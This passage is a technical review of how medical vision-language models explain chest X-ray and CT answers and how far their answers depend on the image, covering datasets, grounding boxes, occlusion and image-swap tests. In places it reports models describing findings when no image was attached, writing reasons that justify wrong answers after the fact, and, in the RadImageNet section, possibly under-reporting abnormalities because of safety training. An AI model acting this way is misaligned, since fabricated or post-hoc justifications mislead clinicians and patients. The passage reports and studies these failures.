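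Free text is even harder to explain. In "small effusion on the left", the word "left" depends on both the image and the four words before it, so a map over the image can explain it only partly. One compromise would be to use the squares to select the finding, its side and its size from fixed lists, and to use the language model only to put the result into a sentence. The map would then account for every fact in the answer, but the model could report only what is on the lists.

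A model that scores small regions separately also can't compare them, which it would need to do to judge the size of the heart or the growth of an effusion. Developers could use larger regions, or score matching regions from both X-rays as a pair, but the larger the region, the less the map shows about what the model used.

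## Boxes and written reasons given with the answer

Another way to explain a free-text answer is to train the model on examples that also contain a box, an outline or a written reason, so that it learns to output these along with the answer. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *GEMeX*, built such a dataset from 151,025 chest X-rays and 1,605,575 questions. One of their training examples shows the complete output that a model learns to produce:

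| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What abnormalities are observed in the left lower lung zone? |
| Answer | Linear atelectasis |
| Reason | Apart from linear atelectasis "located specifically at the left base", the lungs are clear |
| Box | [126, 110, 203, 167] |

Linear atelectasis is a thin band of collapsed lung. The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box in pixels. They seem to be for an image 224 pixels wide, which would make the box about 14 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high on a typical chest X-ray. The box encloses the whole left lower zone because GEMeX's boxes mark anatomical regions, not lesions. The question already names that zone, so a model that has learned where the zone usually lies could produce the box without detecting anything abnormal. The written reason mostly repeats the answer.

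### How a model produces a region

The simplest method treats a box as text. Salcan, Ging and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision–Language Models for Radiology* for RadGrounder, a 3-billion-parameter model for CT and MRI slices. They divided each side of the image into 512 steps and gave each step its own token. The model writes a box as four of these tokens and is trained on them with the same loss as ordinary words.

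Salcan and colleagues also tried a segmentation head, a small extra network that outlines a structure pixel by pixel. When the language model generates a special token, this network uses the vector at that position to draw the outline. Written boxes scored 43.6 and outlines 36.9 on a 100-point scale that combines overlap with naming the right structure, though they caution that a single number cannot compare boxes and outlines fairly. Neither method reduced accuracy on closed questions, which stayed at about 95% on their own test set.

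RadGrounder was trained without manually marked regions. A program called TotalSegmentator outlined the organs and other structures in each scan, and a language model matched them to the structures named in the report. The boxes therefore mark anatomy, as in GEMeX. In one published example, the report describes a 6-millimetre lesion in the left lower lobe. RadGrounder's box has an IoU of 0.95 with the reference box, but the reference box encloses the lobe, so the score does not show that the model found the lesion.

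A model can also learn to draw a heatmap in a training stage of its own. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *MEDIC-AD*, do this in three steps:

1. The model compares each image patch with two learned vectors, one for normal and one for abnormal appearance. The difference gives the patch an anomaly score.
2. It strengthens the features of patches with high scores and condenses them into a few "anomaly tokens". The language model receives these tokens together with the image and the question.
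3. In the last training stage, an extra network combines the anomaly tokens with the image features and learns to reproduce outlines of lesions.

The heatmap and the answer both use the anomaly tokens, so they are more closely linked than UnICLAM's masks and answers were. However, the published formula for the heatmap includes neither the question nor the answer, so every question about an image gets the same map, as with UnICLAM.

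### Who wrote the training explanations

GEMeX starts from Chest ImaGenome, where one report sentence can belong to several overlapping regions. Liu and colleagues had a medical language model choose one region per sentence, following rules that radiologists helped to write. Under one rule, a small effusion belongs to the lower lung zone and a moderate one to the middle and lower zones, so the size of the box depends on an adjective in the report, not on the extent of the fluid in the image. With the final instructions, the model chose the right region for about 98.4% of the sentences in 100 reports, but the team had used the same reports to refine those instructions.

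GPT-4o then received the sentences and region names, but not the X-ray, and wrote 11 questions per image with answers and reasons. Some of the wording reflects this, such as a question about which abnormalities "are mentioned" in the lung fields. The reasons explain how an answer follows from the report, which may differ from how a radiologist would reach it from the image.

Radiologists reviewed the 3,291 machine-written questions for the 300 test images. They corrected about 10 answers and 3 locations and added about 600 questions of their own. So few corrections suggest that GPT-4o copied the reports' content reliably. Radiologists did not review the 1.59 million training questions.

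*VinDr-CXR-VQA* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses better regions, the boxes that radiologists drew around findings in VinDr. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the questions, answers and reasons from each X-ray and its labels and boxes, producing 17,597 sets for 4,394 images. Two radiologists reviewed 100 sets and, after settling seven disagreements, found all 100 acceptable. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 500 sets in the full dataset.

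The reasons are supposed to be 150 to 250 words long, but in the two examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, the whole reference reason is "This finding requires clinical evaluation", which would fit any finding.

*MedThink* (Gai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added written reasons to VQA-RAD, SLAKE and a set of pathology images. GPT-4V drafted each reason from the image, the question and the correct answer, and physicians checked the draft for coherence, relevance and accuracy. If GPT-4V failed three times, a physician wrote the reason, but the team does not report how often this happened. Because GPT-4V had been given the correct answer, it could often justify it from general medical knowledge without recognising the finding in the image.

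| Dataset | Machine-written text | Origin of the regions | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMeX | Nearly all questions, answers and reasons | Anatomical boxes from Chest ImaGenome | Test set only (300 images) |
| VinDr-CXR-VQA | All questions, answers and reasons | Radiologists' boxes around findings | 100 of 17,597 sets |
| MedThink | Most or all first drafts of the reasons | No regions | All reasons |

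### What the trained models achieve

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM with 7 billion parameters, on GEMeX. On the test set, the trained model answered 77.4% of yes-or-no questions and 73.1% of single-choice questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a general model not trained on GEMeX, scored 59.3% and 59.0%. The trained model's boxes had an average IoU of 48% to 55%, depending on the question type, compared with 18% to 29% for GPT-4o-mini's.

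GPT-4o graded each model's written answer and reason against the reference text. On open questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 97.7 and the trained model 97.1, although GPT-4o-mini's boxes had an IoU of only 18%. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini relies on remembered knowledge instead of the image. That may be true, but the model had also never learned GEMeX's regions, and a model can detect a finding without being able to give its coordinates.

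In one of their examples, the trained model correctly chose the lungs, heart and abdomen as the regions with abnormal findings but gave a wrong reason. It mentioned interstitial opacities (a hazy or netlike pattern) in the lungs instead of the pleural effusion given in the reference. GPT-4o still gave the output 87.5 points.

Boxes around individual findings are much harder to draw correctly. After training on VinDr-CXR-VQA, MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from Google, found only 9% of the 5,471 reference boxes, with an IoU of just 0.3 counting as a match. The average IoU was 0.133 over all the boxes the model drew. Nguyen and colleagues highlight an average of 0.615, which covers only the boxes that matched. They blame the low recall partly on a lack of training examples with several lesions, since the validation images have 8.3 boxes on average.

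MEDIC-AD reports far higher overlap on chest X-rays, where its heatmaps had an average IoU of 79.8%, compared with 12.4% for Citrus-V, another medical model that marks regions. The test images came from the same collections as some of MEDIC-AD's training outlines, which gave it an advantage. Its overlap is also higher than that between radiologists in Saporta and colleagues' study, so MEDIC-AD may have partly learned how this dataset's annotators draw outlines.

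On four datasets it was not trained on, MEDIC-AD also detected abnormal images slightly better than the model it builds on, with an average F1 score of 91.6 compared with 88.7. F1 combines the share of reported abnormalities that are real with the share of real ones that the model reports. Park and colleagues describe the heatmaps as consistent with the model's reasoning, but their localisation test measures only overlap with lesions.

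Learning about location may also improve the answers. *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models*, presented by Farooq, Taj and colleagues at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, reported accuracy gains from training models on extra versions of every image, in which anatomical structures were coloured or cut out. After training, the models need only the original image, and they output no boxes. The largest gain was for a small model, SmolVLM, whose accuracy on VQA-RAD rose from 55.4% to 61.6%. On questions about anatomy and position, it improved by 8.0%.

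Farooq and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better localisation, but they also changed the training loss and the way the model groups image patches. The extra images alone raised accuracy only to 57.3%, and they did not test the other two changes without those images. Questions about location also count towards overall accuracy, so a gain on them raises the total even if the model's other answers stay the same.

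### Answer first or reason first

A model that writes one token at a time can use only what it has already written. In GEMeX's format the answer $A$ comes first, then the reason $R$ and the box $B$. For an image $I$ and a question $Q$, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(A, R, B \mid I, Q) = P(A \mid I, Q)\; P(R \mid I, Q, A)\; P(B \mid I, Q, A, R)$$

The first factor contains neither the reason nor the box, so they cannot have caused the answer. They may still correctly describe what caused the answer if the same image features led to all three, but the training does not require this. It rewards a reason that resembles the reference text.

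Gai and colleagues used a small model with 223 million parameters to compare different orders of giving the reason and the answer. In the two-stage version, one model writes the reason and a second model uses it to answer the question. The table gives accuracy on closed questions.

| Order | VQA-RAD with reasons | SLAKE with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Answer, then reason | 83.5% | 86.3% |
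| Reason, then answer | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| Reason and answer from separate models | 80.5% | 79.1% |

Training on reasons helped most when the model wrote them after the answer, so the reasons could not influence the answer. The gain on VQA-RAD was about 12 of 272 questions. Learning to write reasons probably improved the features that the model also uses for answers. When the reason came first, accuracy fell below that of the model without reasons, perhaps because mistakes in the reason carried over into the answer.

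A reason written after the answer also tends to support the answer when it is wrong. When asked about a scan with a mass in the lower left lung, the model answered "no" and then explained that there was no evidence of any masses. The reason cannot have caused this error because it came after the answer, although Gai and colleagues write that faulty reasons misguide the model.

Gemini Pro's accuracy on the VQA-RAD questions rose from 73.5% to 79.8% when it was given MedThink's reasons. Some or all of this gain may have come from copying MedThink's answers rather than from using its reasoning, since a reason that ends by supporting "not healthy" gives away the answer, and MedThink was the more accurate of the two models.

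When a model writes its reason before its answer, the reason can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the reason, for example by deleting the sentence about an effusion, and checking whether the answer changes. Even if the answer changes, the test doesn't show why the model wrote that reason. In the invented pneumothorax case, the model could write "air at the top of the lung" because it had detected the drain, and then base its answer on that sentence.

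### A score for sounding medical

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *MedXplain-VQA*, combined most of these kinds of explanation in one system and tested it on microscope images of tissue rather than radiology images. The BLIP-2 model gives a short answer, Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for it, and a program draws boxes around the hottest areas. Google's Gemini 1.5 then uses all of this to write a longer answer, with a chain of six reasoning steps in the fullest versions of the system. The heatmap therefore explains BLIP-2's answer, while the user reads text written by Gemini.

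The team considered ordinary text measures unsuitable because the reference answers average 1.8 words and the explanations average 57, so they combined five measures into one score. The table compares the basic system with the version that scored highest.

| Measure | Weight | Basic system | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | 25% | 0.386 | 0.435 |
| Coherence | 25% | 0.802 | 0.892 |
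| Clinical structure | 20% | 0.403 | 0.370 |
| Attention quality | 15% | None | 0.959 |
| Reasoning confidence | 15% | None | 0.890 |
| Composite | | 0.378 | 0.683 |

The basic system produces no heatmap and no reasoning steps, so it gets zero for the last two measures. They account for 0.277 of the 0.305-point difference, or about 91%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having these components at all. Clinical structure got slightly worse.

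None of the five measures assesses whether the answer is correct. A well-organised wrong diagnosis full of medical terms could score highly, and reasoning confidence measures the confidence the system assigns to its own steps. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no physicians assessed the explanations, call this a critical gap and leave such an assessment to future work.

### CheXthought: reasons from radiologists

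In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries rather than having a machine write them. The participants reasoned aloud about chest X-rays while moving the cursor over the areas they were discussing. The dataset contains 103,592 transcripts and 6.6 million cursor positions for 50,312 X-rays. A typical transcript has 117 words and took about five minutes. The cursor positions record where participants chose to point, unlike the eye-tracking data behind GazeX, which record gaze.

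Participants could open the original report after about two minutes, so some of their reasoning may justify a conclusion they had just read, as GPT-4V's reasoning did in MedThink.

The experts agreed much more on some findings than on others, scoring 0.92 for pneumothorax but 0.30 for pneumonia on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The areas they pointed to on the same X-ray had an average IoU of 0.60. Their search patterns also differed. Participants who covered most of the chest matched the original report 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those who stayed near the centre. A model's reason or box can therefore match one expert's but not another's.

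Three other radiologists rated the reasoning for 300 cases from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. The experts' transcripts averaged 4.81, GPT-5.2's 4.14, MedGemma 1.5's 4.13 and Claude Opus 4.5's 3.89. The gap was widest for describing locations, where the experts scored 4.88 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.50. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Sharma and colleagues then trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B on the same X-rays paired with different texts, and tested them on 600 X-rays from two other collections. The copy trained on experts' reasoning and cursor positions, CheXthought-VLM, was 62.7% accurate. Accuracy was 52.3% with reasoning alone, 50.5% with ordinary reports, and 40.3% with no extra training. MedGemma 1.5 scored 58.5%, not significantly lower than CheXthought-VLM's score. Nearly all the benefit of the cursor positions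 came from one of the two collections, where accuracy was 59.0% with them and 40.3% without.

Training on reasoning by GPT-5.2 reduced accuracy to 25.0%, even though the radiologists had rated that reasoning fairly highly. Convincing text can evidently be poor training material. The machine-written datasets above may have the same problem, although the models that wrote them had reports or correct answers to work from.

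The team used four tests to see whether the models' reasoning followed the images. The first three tests used 300 X-rays, and the last used 100 cases per ordering.

| Test | CheXthought-VLM | Reasoning only | Qwen3-VL-8B | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image: reports a finding anyway | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relevant region blacked out: still reports the finding | 4% | 6% | 19.6% | 47.4% |
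| Blurred image: mentions poor quality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Low resolution: mentions poor quality | 90% | 30% | 62% | 12% |
| Series in the correct order: describes the change correctly | 95% | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Series in reverse order | 87% | Not tested | Not tested | 24% |
| Series in random order | 80% | Not tested | Not tested | 43% |

In the first test, the researchers asked each model to interpret an X-ray step by step but attached no image, and all four models reported findings every time. Training on experts' reasoning did not prevent this. A detailed description of a scan therefore does not prove that the model received an image. Swapping one patient's image for another's tests whether a model that does receive an image uses it.

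The results for hidden regions look good for CheXthought-VLM but are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often each model named the finding before they hid the region, and a model that rarely reports a finding will also rarely report it when the region is hidden. Qwen3-VL-8B named pneumonia in only 2.6% of the pneumonia cases with a hidden region, but it had classified only 4.3% of abnormal X-rays correctly in the accuracy test. The team also did not black out an unrelated region for comparison, so part of the effect may come from the black patch itself. MedGemma 1.5's result ranged from 0% for pleural effusion to 75% for pneumothorax.

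The image-quality test lacks a comparison with the sharp originals, so a model that always reported poor quality would score 100%. About 41% of the experts' transcripts describe images of less than ideal quality. The models still score differently on the low-resolution images, and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse on them after training on reasoning without cursor positions.

Reordering the scans gives the clearest evidence that CheXthought-VLM uses the images. A model that assumed patients usually get better, or always get worse, should describe most reversed series incorrectly. MedGemma 1.5 fell from 59% to 24%, while CheXthought-VLM fell only from 95% to 87%. CheXthought-VLM's lower score on random orders suggests that it still relies somewhat on the usual sequence.

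When the team added the experts' cursor positions to the training, the average correlation between the model's Grad-CAM heatmaps and the experts' cursor maps, a proxy for their attention, fell from 0.083 to −0.004. Either the model became more accurate without using the regions that experts use, or it began to use those regions more and Grad-CAM failed to show the change.

Cursor paths also helped as hints at the answering stage. The team wrote the experts' search paths into the prompt as text and compared them with random points. When Qwen3-VL-8B had at first found nothing correct, a narrow path led it to the missed findings 70% of the time, compared with 12% for random points. For MedGemma 1.5, the figures were 76% and 41%. But the hints also added 0.3 to 1.2 false findings per image on normal X-rays that the models had first read correctly.

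### Checking an explanation against the image

Boxes and reasons can be useful even if they don't show what caused the answer. Salcan and colleagues call RadGrounder's outputs "spatially verifiable", meaning that a reader can compare the box with the scan. If the model reports a pneumothorax and draws a box at the top of the right lung, a radiologist can look there for the edge of the collapsed lung and check the finding without knowing how the model reached it.

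This helps in the invented case of the second patient, whose lung had re-expanded around the drain. The model wrongly answers "yes" and boxes the top of the lung. A radiologist who checks the box finds normal lung there and rejects the answer, without needing to know that the model relied on the drain. A precise box is easier to refute than a heatmap, which may cover half the chest without making clear what the reader should find there.

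A reader can use the box and written reason to check an answer only if they are specific. If the box covers a whole lobe, the reader still has to search it for a 6-millimetre lesion. A reason such as "requires clinical evaluation" gives the reader nothing to check, because it cannot be wrong. Answers that a finding is absent are even harder to check. In one GEMeX example, the answer is that the lungs show no abnormalities, the stated reason is that they are clear, and the box encloses both lungs. Confirming this takes as long as reading the lungs without the model.

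Some findings remain doubtful even when the box is in the right place. The experts in CheXthought often disagreed about pneumonia, so a reader may look at the boxed haze and still not know whether the model is right. Readers must also be able and willing to check the image, and clinicians can rely too heavily on a well-written reason.

A radiologist who checks one answer also learns little about the next. For the first patient, who did have a pneumothorax, the radiologist would accept both the box and the reason without noticing that the model had relied on the drain. A hospital could approve hundreds of such answers and learn nothing about how the model handles a pneumothorax before a drain is inserted, which is when the answer matters most. In those cases the model might answer "no", which would leave the radiologist no box to check.

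## Whether the answer depends on the image

Image reliance is how much a model's answer changes when the image changes and the question stays the same. Suppose a doctor asks "Is there a pleural effusion?" about an X-ray that shows one, then about an X-ray that doesn't. If the model would answer "yes" for any X-ray, no region of the first image explains its "yes", even if a heatmap covers the effusion. It therefore makes sense to measure image reliance before judging any visual explanation.

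### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five of the systems take an image and a question. Two are text-only controls that receive just the question. The eighth, the image encoder RAD-DINO with a simple classifier for each finding, receives just the image.

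The questions come from three sources. Of these questions, 452 name a finding that a radiologist has marked with a box. Another 1,400 cover 13 findings, with 50 X-rays that show each finding and 50 that don't, plus 100 normal X-rays. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report, usually one with a deliberate error, describes the X-ray.

For the 1,852 questions about findings, the team replaced each X-ray twice and left the question alone. A question about a patient with pneumonia went once with an X-ray of another patient with pneumonia (a same-label swap) and once with an X-ray of a patient without it (an opposite-label swap). Two rates summarise what happened to the answers that were correct on the original X-ray:

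- The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate is the share that changed after the opposite-label swap.

MedGemma-1.5-4B, for example, had 1,249 correct answers. It kept 76.1% of them after the same-label swap, so it changed 23.9%. After the opposite-label swap it changed 53.5%. The difference is

$$53.5 - (100 - 76.1) = 29.6$$

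percentage points. Subtracting the first kind of change matters because some models change their answers whenever the picture changes. A system that gives one answer to every image gets a difference of 0, and a system that reads every replacement correctly gets 100.

| System | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 72.2% (findings only) |
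| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% |

Gemma's difference is slightly off from the other two columns because it counts only the questions that Gemma answered under both swaps.

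LLaVA-Med-7B receives the X-ray but answers "yes" whatever it shows, so it behaves like the text-only controls. Mistral-Small-4 reacts to the image, but it changed 13.6% of its correct answers when the label stayed the same and 15.0% when the label reversed, so its changes don't follow the finding. The other four systems' answers follow the label to some extent. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. The team ran a converted version of LLaVA-Med and a compressed version of Mistral and didn't check either against the original, so the results for these two may not hold for the originals.

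The four systems that use the image still kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the label reversed. In some of these cases, the systems were probably using the image but misreading it. RAD-DINO kept 40.5% even though it has no question to answer from. Its classifiers may lean towards the more common label, but many of the answers it kept must be misreadings of the new X-ray. The flip rate therefore depends on accuracy as well as image reliance. A system that used only the image and was right 70% of the time would flip only about 70% of its answers.

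A good result on the swaps also doesn't show what the model used in the image. The invented model that detects a chest drain instead of a pneumothorax would do well, because most replacement X-rays without a pneumothorax would also have no drain, and the model would correctly switch to "no". Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the finding, so the devices, other diseases and direction of the X-ray beam could all differ. On the questions where both replacements had the same beam direction as the original, the four differences ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. Some of the overall effect may therefore have come from the beam direction.

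### What a model can score without the image

The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 55.3% on the full question set, higher than two systems that received the X-rays. It declined to answer 251 of the questions about report sentences. Counting every non-answer as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%, which is still higher than both of those systems' scores.

On the 452 questions with boxes, MedGemma-27B scored 91.8%, ahead of every multimodal model that uses the image. These questions come from MS-CXR, a dataset that records where findings are. Every X-ray in it shows the finding named in the question, so always answering "yes" would score 100%. MedGemma-27B answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 questions where a finding may be absent, the same tendency led to a score of 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

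Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It averages the share of "yes" questions and the share of "no" questions that a system gets right, so any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that need the image, Gemma-4 reached 63.4% and the text-only MedGemma reached 53.0%. This 10.4-point gap is the largest for any multimodal system and estimates the X-ray's contribution more fairly than Gemma's 68.8% accuracy does. On the report sentences alone, Gemma and Qwen had no better balanced accuracy than the text-only model.

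Taking the image away from a multimodal model is a simpler test, but the result is hard to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same square of random noise, then with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma refused most of the cat questions, typically with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When Gemma, Qwen or MedGemma-1.5 answered a question about a finding, the answer was always "no", so their accuracy was the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. The same model would therefore seem to rely heavily on images in a dataset where disease is common, and hardly at all in one where most patients are healthy.

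Consistent answers don't prove that a model relies on the image either. *PSF-Med* (2026), which measures how often medical models change their answers when a question is reworded, reports low rates of change for MedGemma-27B. But the model's answers also agreed 84% to 89% of the time with those it gave for a blank white image. A model that answers from the wording of a question can be very consistent because it ignores the image, which is the part of the input that varies between patients.

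Closed models can also score well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and did not mention that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

Part of the accuracy that remains without images is luck. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes-or-no, so guessing gives 50%, which is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80% with images. The results from MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, are more informative because each question has five options and guessing gives only 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% and 37.9%, so the stronger model lost about half of its accuracy. Some questions also describe the patient's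 case, and models can legitimately use that text.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without ever receiving an X-ray, the model outscored all the leading multimodal models on held-out questions and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote reasons that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

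The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some of these questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions ($1 - 0.8^3$). Many of the deleted questions may therefore require the image.

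### How question design makes the image necessary

RadImageNet-VQA shows that better questions can prevent most of these shortcuts. Butsanets and colleagues tested several models on its CT and MRI questions without the images. On open questions, accuracy was between 2% and 10%, compared with 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On multiple-choice questions, it was about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

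The older datasets contain questions that a medical student could answer without seeing the image. "Where does the left renal vein connect to?" has the same answer, the inferior vena cava, in practically every patient. "Which organ is part of the urinary system?" is nearly as easy. Other questions can be answered correctly by guessing the most common answer. For example, when asked which disease is shown in the right lung, MedGemma-4B answers "pneumonia" with or without the image.

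Three choices in RadImageNet-VQA work against this:

- The wrong options for a disease question come from the same part of the body. If a question about a knee offered a torn meniscus, gallstones, pneumonia and a stroke, the word "knee" would settle it. Four knee conditions leave the model with nothing to go on except the scan.
- Every multiple-choice question about a disease includes the option "no pathology seen", so a model cannot assume that something is wrong.
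- Yes-or-no questions about organs and diseases come in pairs, one with each answer. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of them right.

The questions still contain some hints about the answers. Without the image, the medical model Lingshu-7B answered 9.4% of open questions correctly, partly by naming a common disease of the body region mentioned in the question, such as osteoarthritis for a knee. MedGemma-4B nearly always chose "no pathology seen", which is correct only for healthy patients.

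The yes-or-no questions about whether a scan is abnormal are not balanced in this way. Since 71.9% of the test images are abnormal, always answering "yes" would score 71.9%, and always answering "no" would score 28.1%. GPT-5, given the images, scored 27.5%, which is consistent with answering "no" almost regardless of the scan. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models like GPT-5 reluctant to report abnormalities. A model can therefore fail to use the image even when a question requires it, though such questions make the failure detectable.

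The near-chance results also come from models that had not been trained on RadImageNet-VQA. Its questions follow a limited number of templates, and some diseases are much more common in it than others. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on ReXVQA. A text-only model trained the same way on RadImageNet-VQA's millions of questions might find patterns that models not trained on them miss.

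### Hiding the marked region

Swapping images tests whether the answer depends on the image as a whole. To test whether it depends on the finding, Lotfinia and colleagues took the 452 X-rays on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, covered the box with a black rectangle, and counted how many correct "yes" answers changed to "no".

| Finding | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-VL-32B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | RAD-DINO |
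|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 50.0% | 29.6% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Pneumonia | 46.2% | 34.5% | 53.1% | 17.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 48.0% | 3.0% | 35.1% | 1.0% |
| Consolidation | 9.2% | 32.7% | 37.7% | 1.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 5.9% | 25.0% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Atelectasis | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lung opacity | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All findings | 29.8% | 17.5% | 33.5% | 6.3% |

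The table leaves out pneumothorax because there was so little to test. Of 37 cases, Gemma had two correct answers and Qwen one.

To account for the effect of the black rectangle itself, the team also placed one of the same size elsewhere. A rectangle in a far corner of the image changed 3.0% to 9.8% of the three multimodal models' correct answers. One at a matched position, usually the marked region's mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 9.6% to 15.3%. Gemma and MedGemma clearly depend more on the marked region than on the matched one. For Qwen, covering the marked region changed 17.5% of correct answers, only 4 points more than the 13.5% changed by covering the matched one.

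A user cannot take a model's high confidence as a sign that it relied on the finding in the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for the correct answers that changed under the rectangle and 99.7% for those that did not. For Qwen, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. This difference is partly expected, since an answer that starts at 82% needs a smaller drop to become a "no".

### What radiologists did with hidden regions

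Three radiologists answered the same kind of questions, some with the rectangles in place. On 200 uncovered X-rays, half with the finding in question, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels while the systems received them at 224 by 224. Most errors by the four systems that used the image were false positives. These systems answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding.

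All three radiologists also read a second set of 80 X-rays, all showing the finding. They scored 58.8% to 81.3%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" each time, and the text-only MedGemma scored 83.8%. A study that compared models with doctors on these images alone would have ranked two systems that don't use the X-ray above all three radiologists.

The radiologists' answers about the covered X-rays are the most useful part of the study for judging occlusion as a method. The table gives the share of their correct answers that changed when the rectangle covered the marked region.

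| Reader | 100 X-rays with the finding, from the balanced set | Second set of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A (86.0% accurate on the balanced set) | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Radiologist B (82.0% accurate on the balanced set) | 13.3% | 0% |
| Radiologist C | Did not read this set | 23.1% |

On the second set, radiologist B answered 47 questions correctly, and still got all 47 right with the marked region blacked out. This result appears only in a supplementary table. B evidently reads X-rays, and several features of the test can explain the result. Had a model produced it, the usual conclusion would be that the model's answers did not depend on the finding.

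The readers were instructed to judge from the rest of the image whether the rectangle covered the part they needed. Disease often leaves signs in more than one place, and for 176 of the 452 X-ray questions, the finding had several boxes and the rectangle covered only one of them.

Many of the boxes were also poor. Radiologist A judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes in the balanced set covered the main location of the finding. For those 50, A changed 62.2% of the correct answers and B changed 24.4%. In a separate sample of 120 boxes, one radiologist accepted 58 and another accepted 47. Each accepted at most one of the 15 edema boxes, so the highest percentages in the table of findings are based on the least reliable boxes.

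Finally, the rectangle may have revealed the answer. The team covered regions only on X-rays that showed the finding, so a reader who noticed the pattern could have answered "yes" whenever a rectangle appeared. Each reader also saw the same X-rays uncovered in other sessions and may have remembered them. A model has no memory of earlier images, but it could still use the rectangle's width, because a box drawn tightly around an enlarged heart leaves a black rectangle as wide as the heart. This could be one reason RAD-DINO still reported an enlarged heart in 99 of 100 cases with the heart hidden.

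It is therefore not known how often a model should change its answer under occlusion. On the 100 X-rays from the balanced set, the three multimodal models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7% of their correct answers. These rates fall between those of the two radiologists, but the radiologists differed so much that this is only weak evidence in the models' favor. RAD-DINO depended on the image more than any other system when images were swapped, yet it had the lowest rate of the four when rectangles covered the findings. An unchanged answer is thus poor evidence that a model ignored the finding, and the same doubt applies to the blacked-out regions in CheXthought's tests. A changed answer is better evidence that the model used the finding, provided that covering an equal area elsewhere changes far fewer answers. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest covering every box of a finding at once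 and having several radiologists draw the regions. The radiologists who answer the questions should also be given covered X-rays of patients without the finding.

### The leading closed models

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test closed models, because they needed token probabilities to analyze confidence and had to fix the settings for every run. The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from Gurram and colleagues, who tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. They edited the lesion out of the image instead of covering it with a black rectangle.

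The models reported far fewer lesions after the edit, so their answers depend on the image. But they still reported roughly half of the lesions, well above their rate of false reports on lesion-free images. Visible remnants of the lesions may account for some of the excess. The rest could come from a bias toward reporting disease or from signs elsewhere in the image that often accompany a lesion, and the edit alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

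Swapping in a healthy patient's image would help separate the two, because that image has neither the lesion nor its side effects. The test requires only labelled X-rays and a few thousand extra questions, without bounding boxes, image editing or access to the model's internals. A hospital could run it on its own images before buying a closed model.

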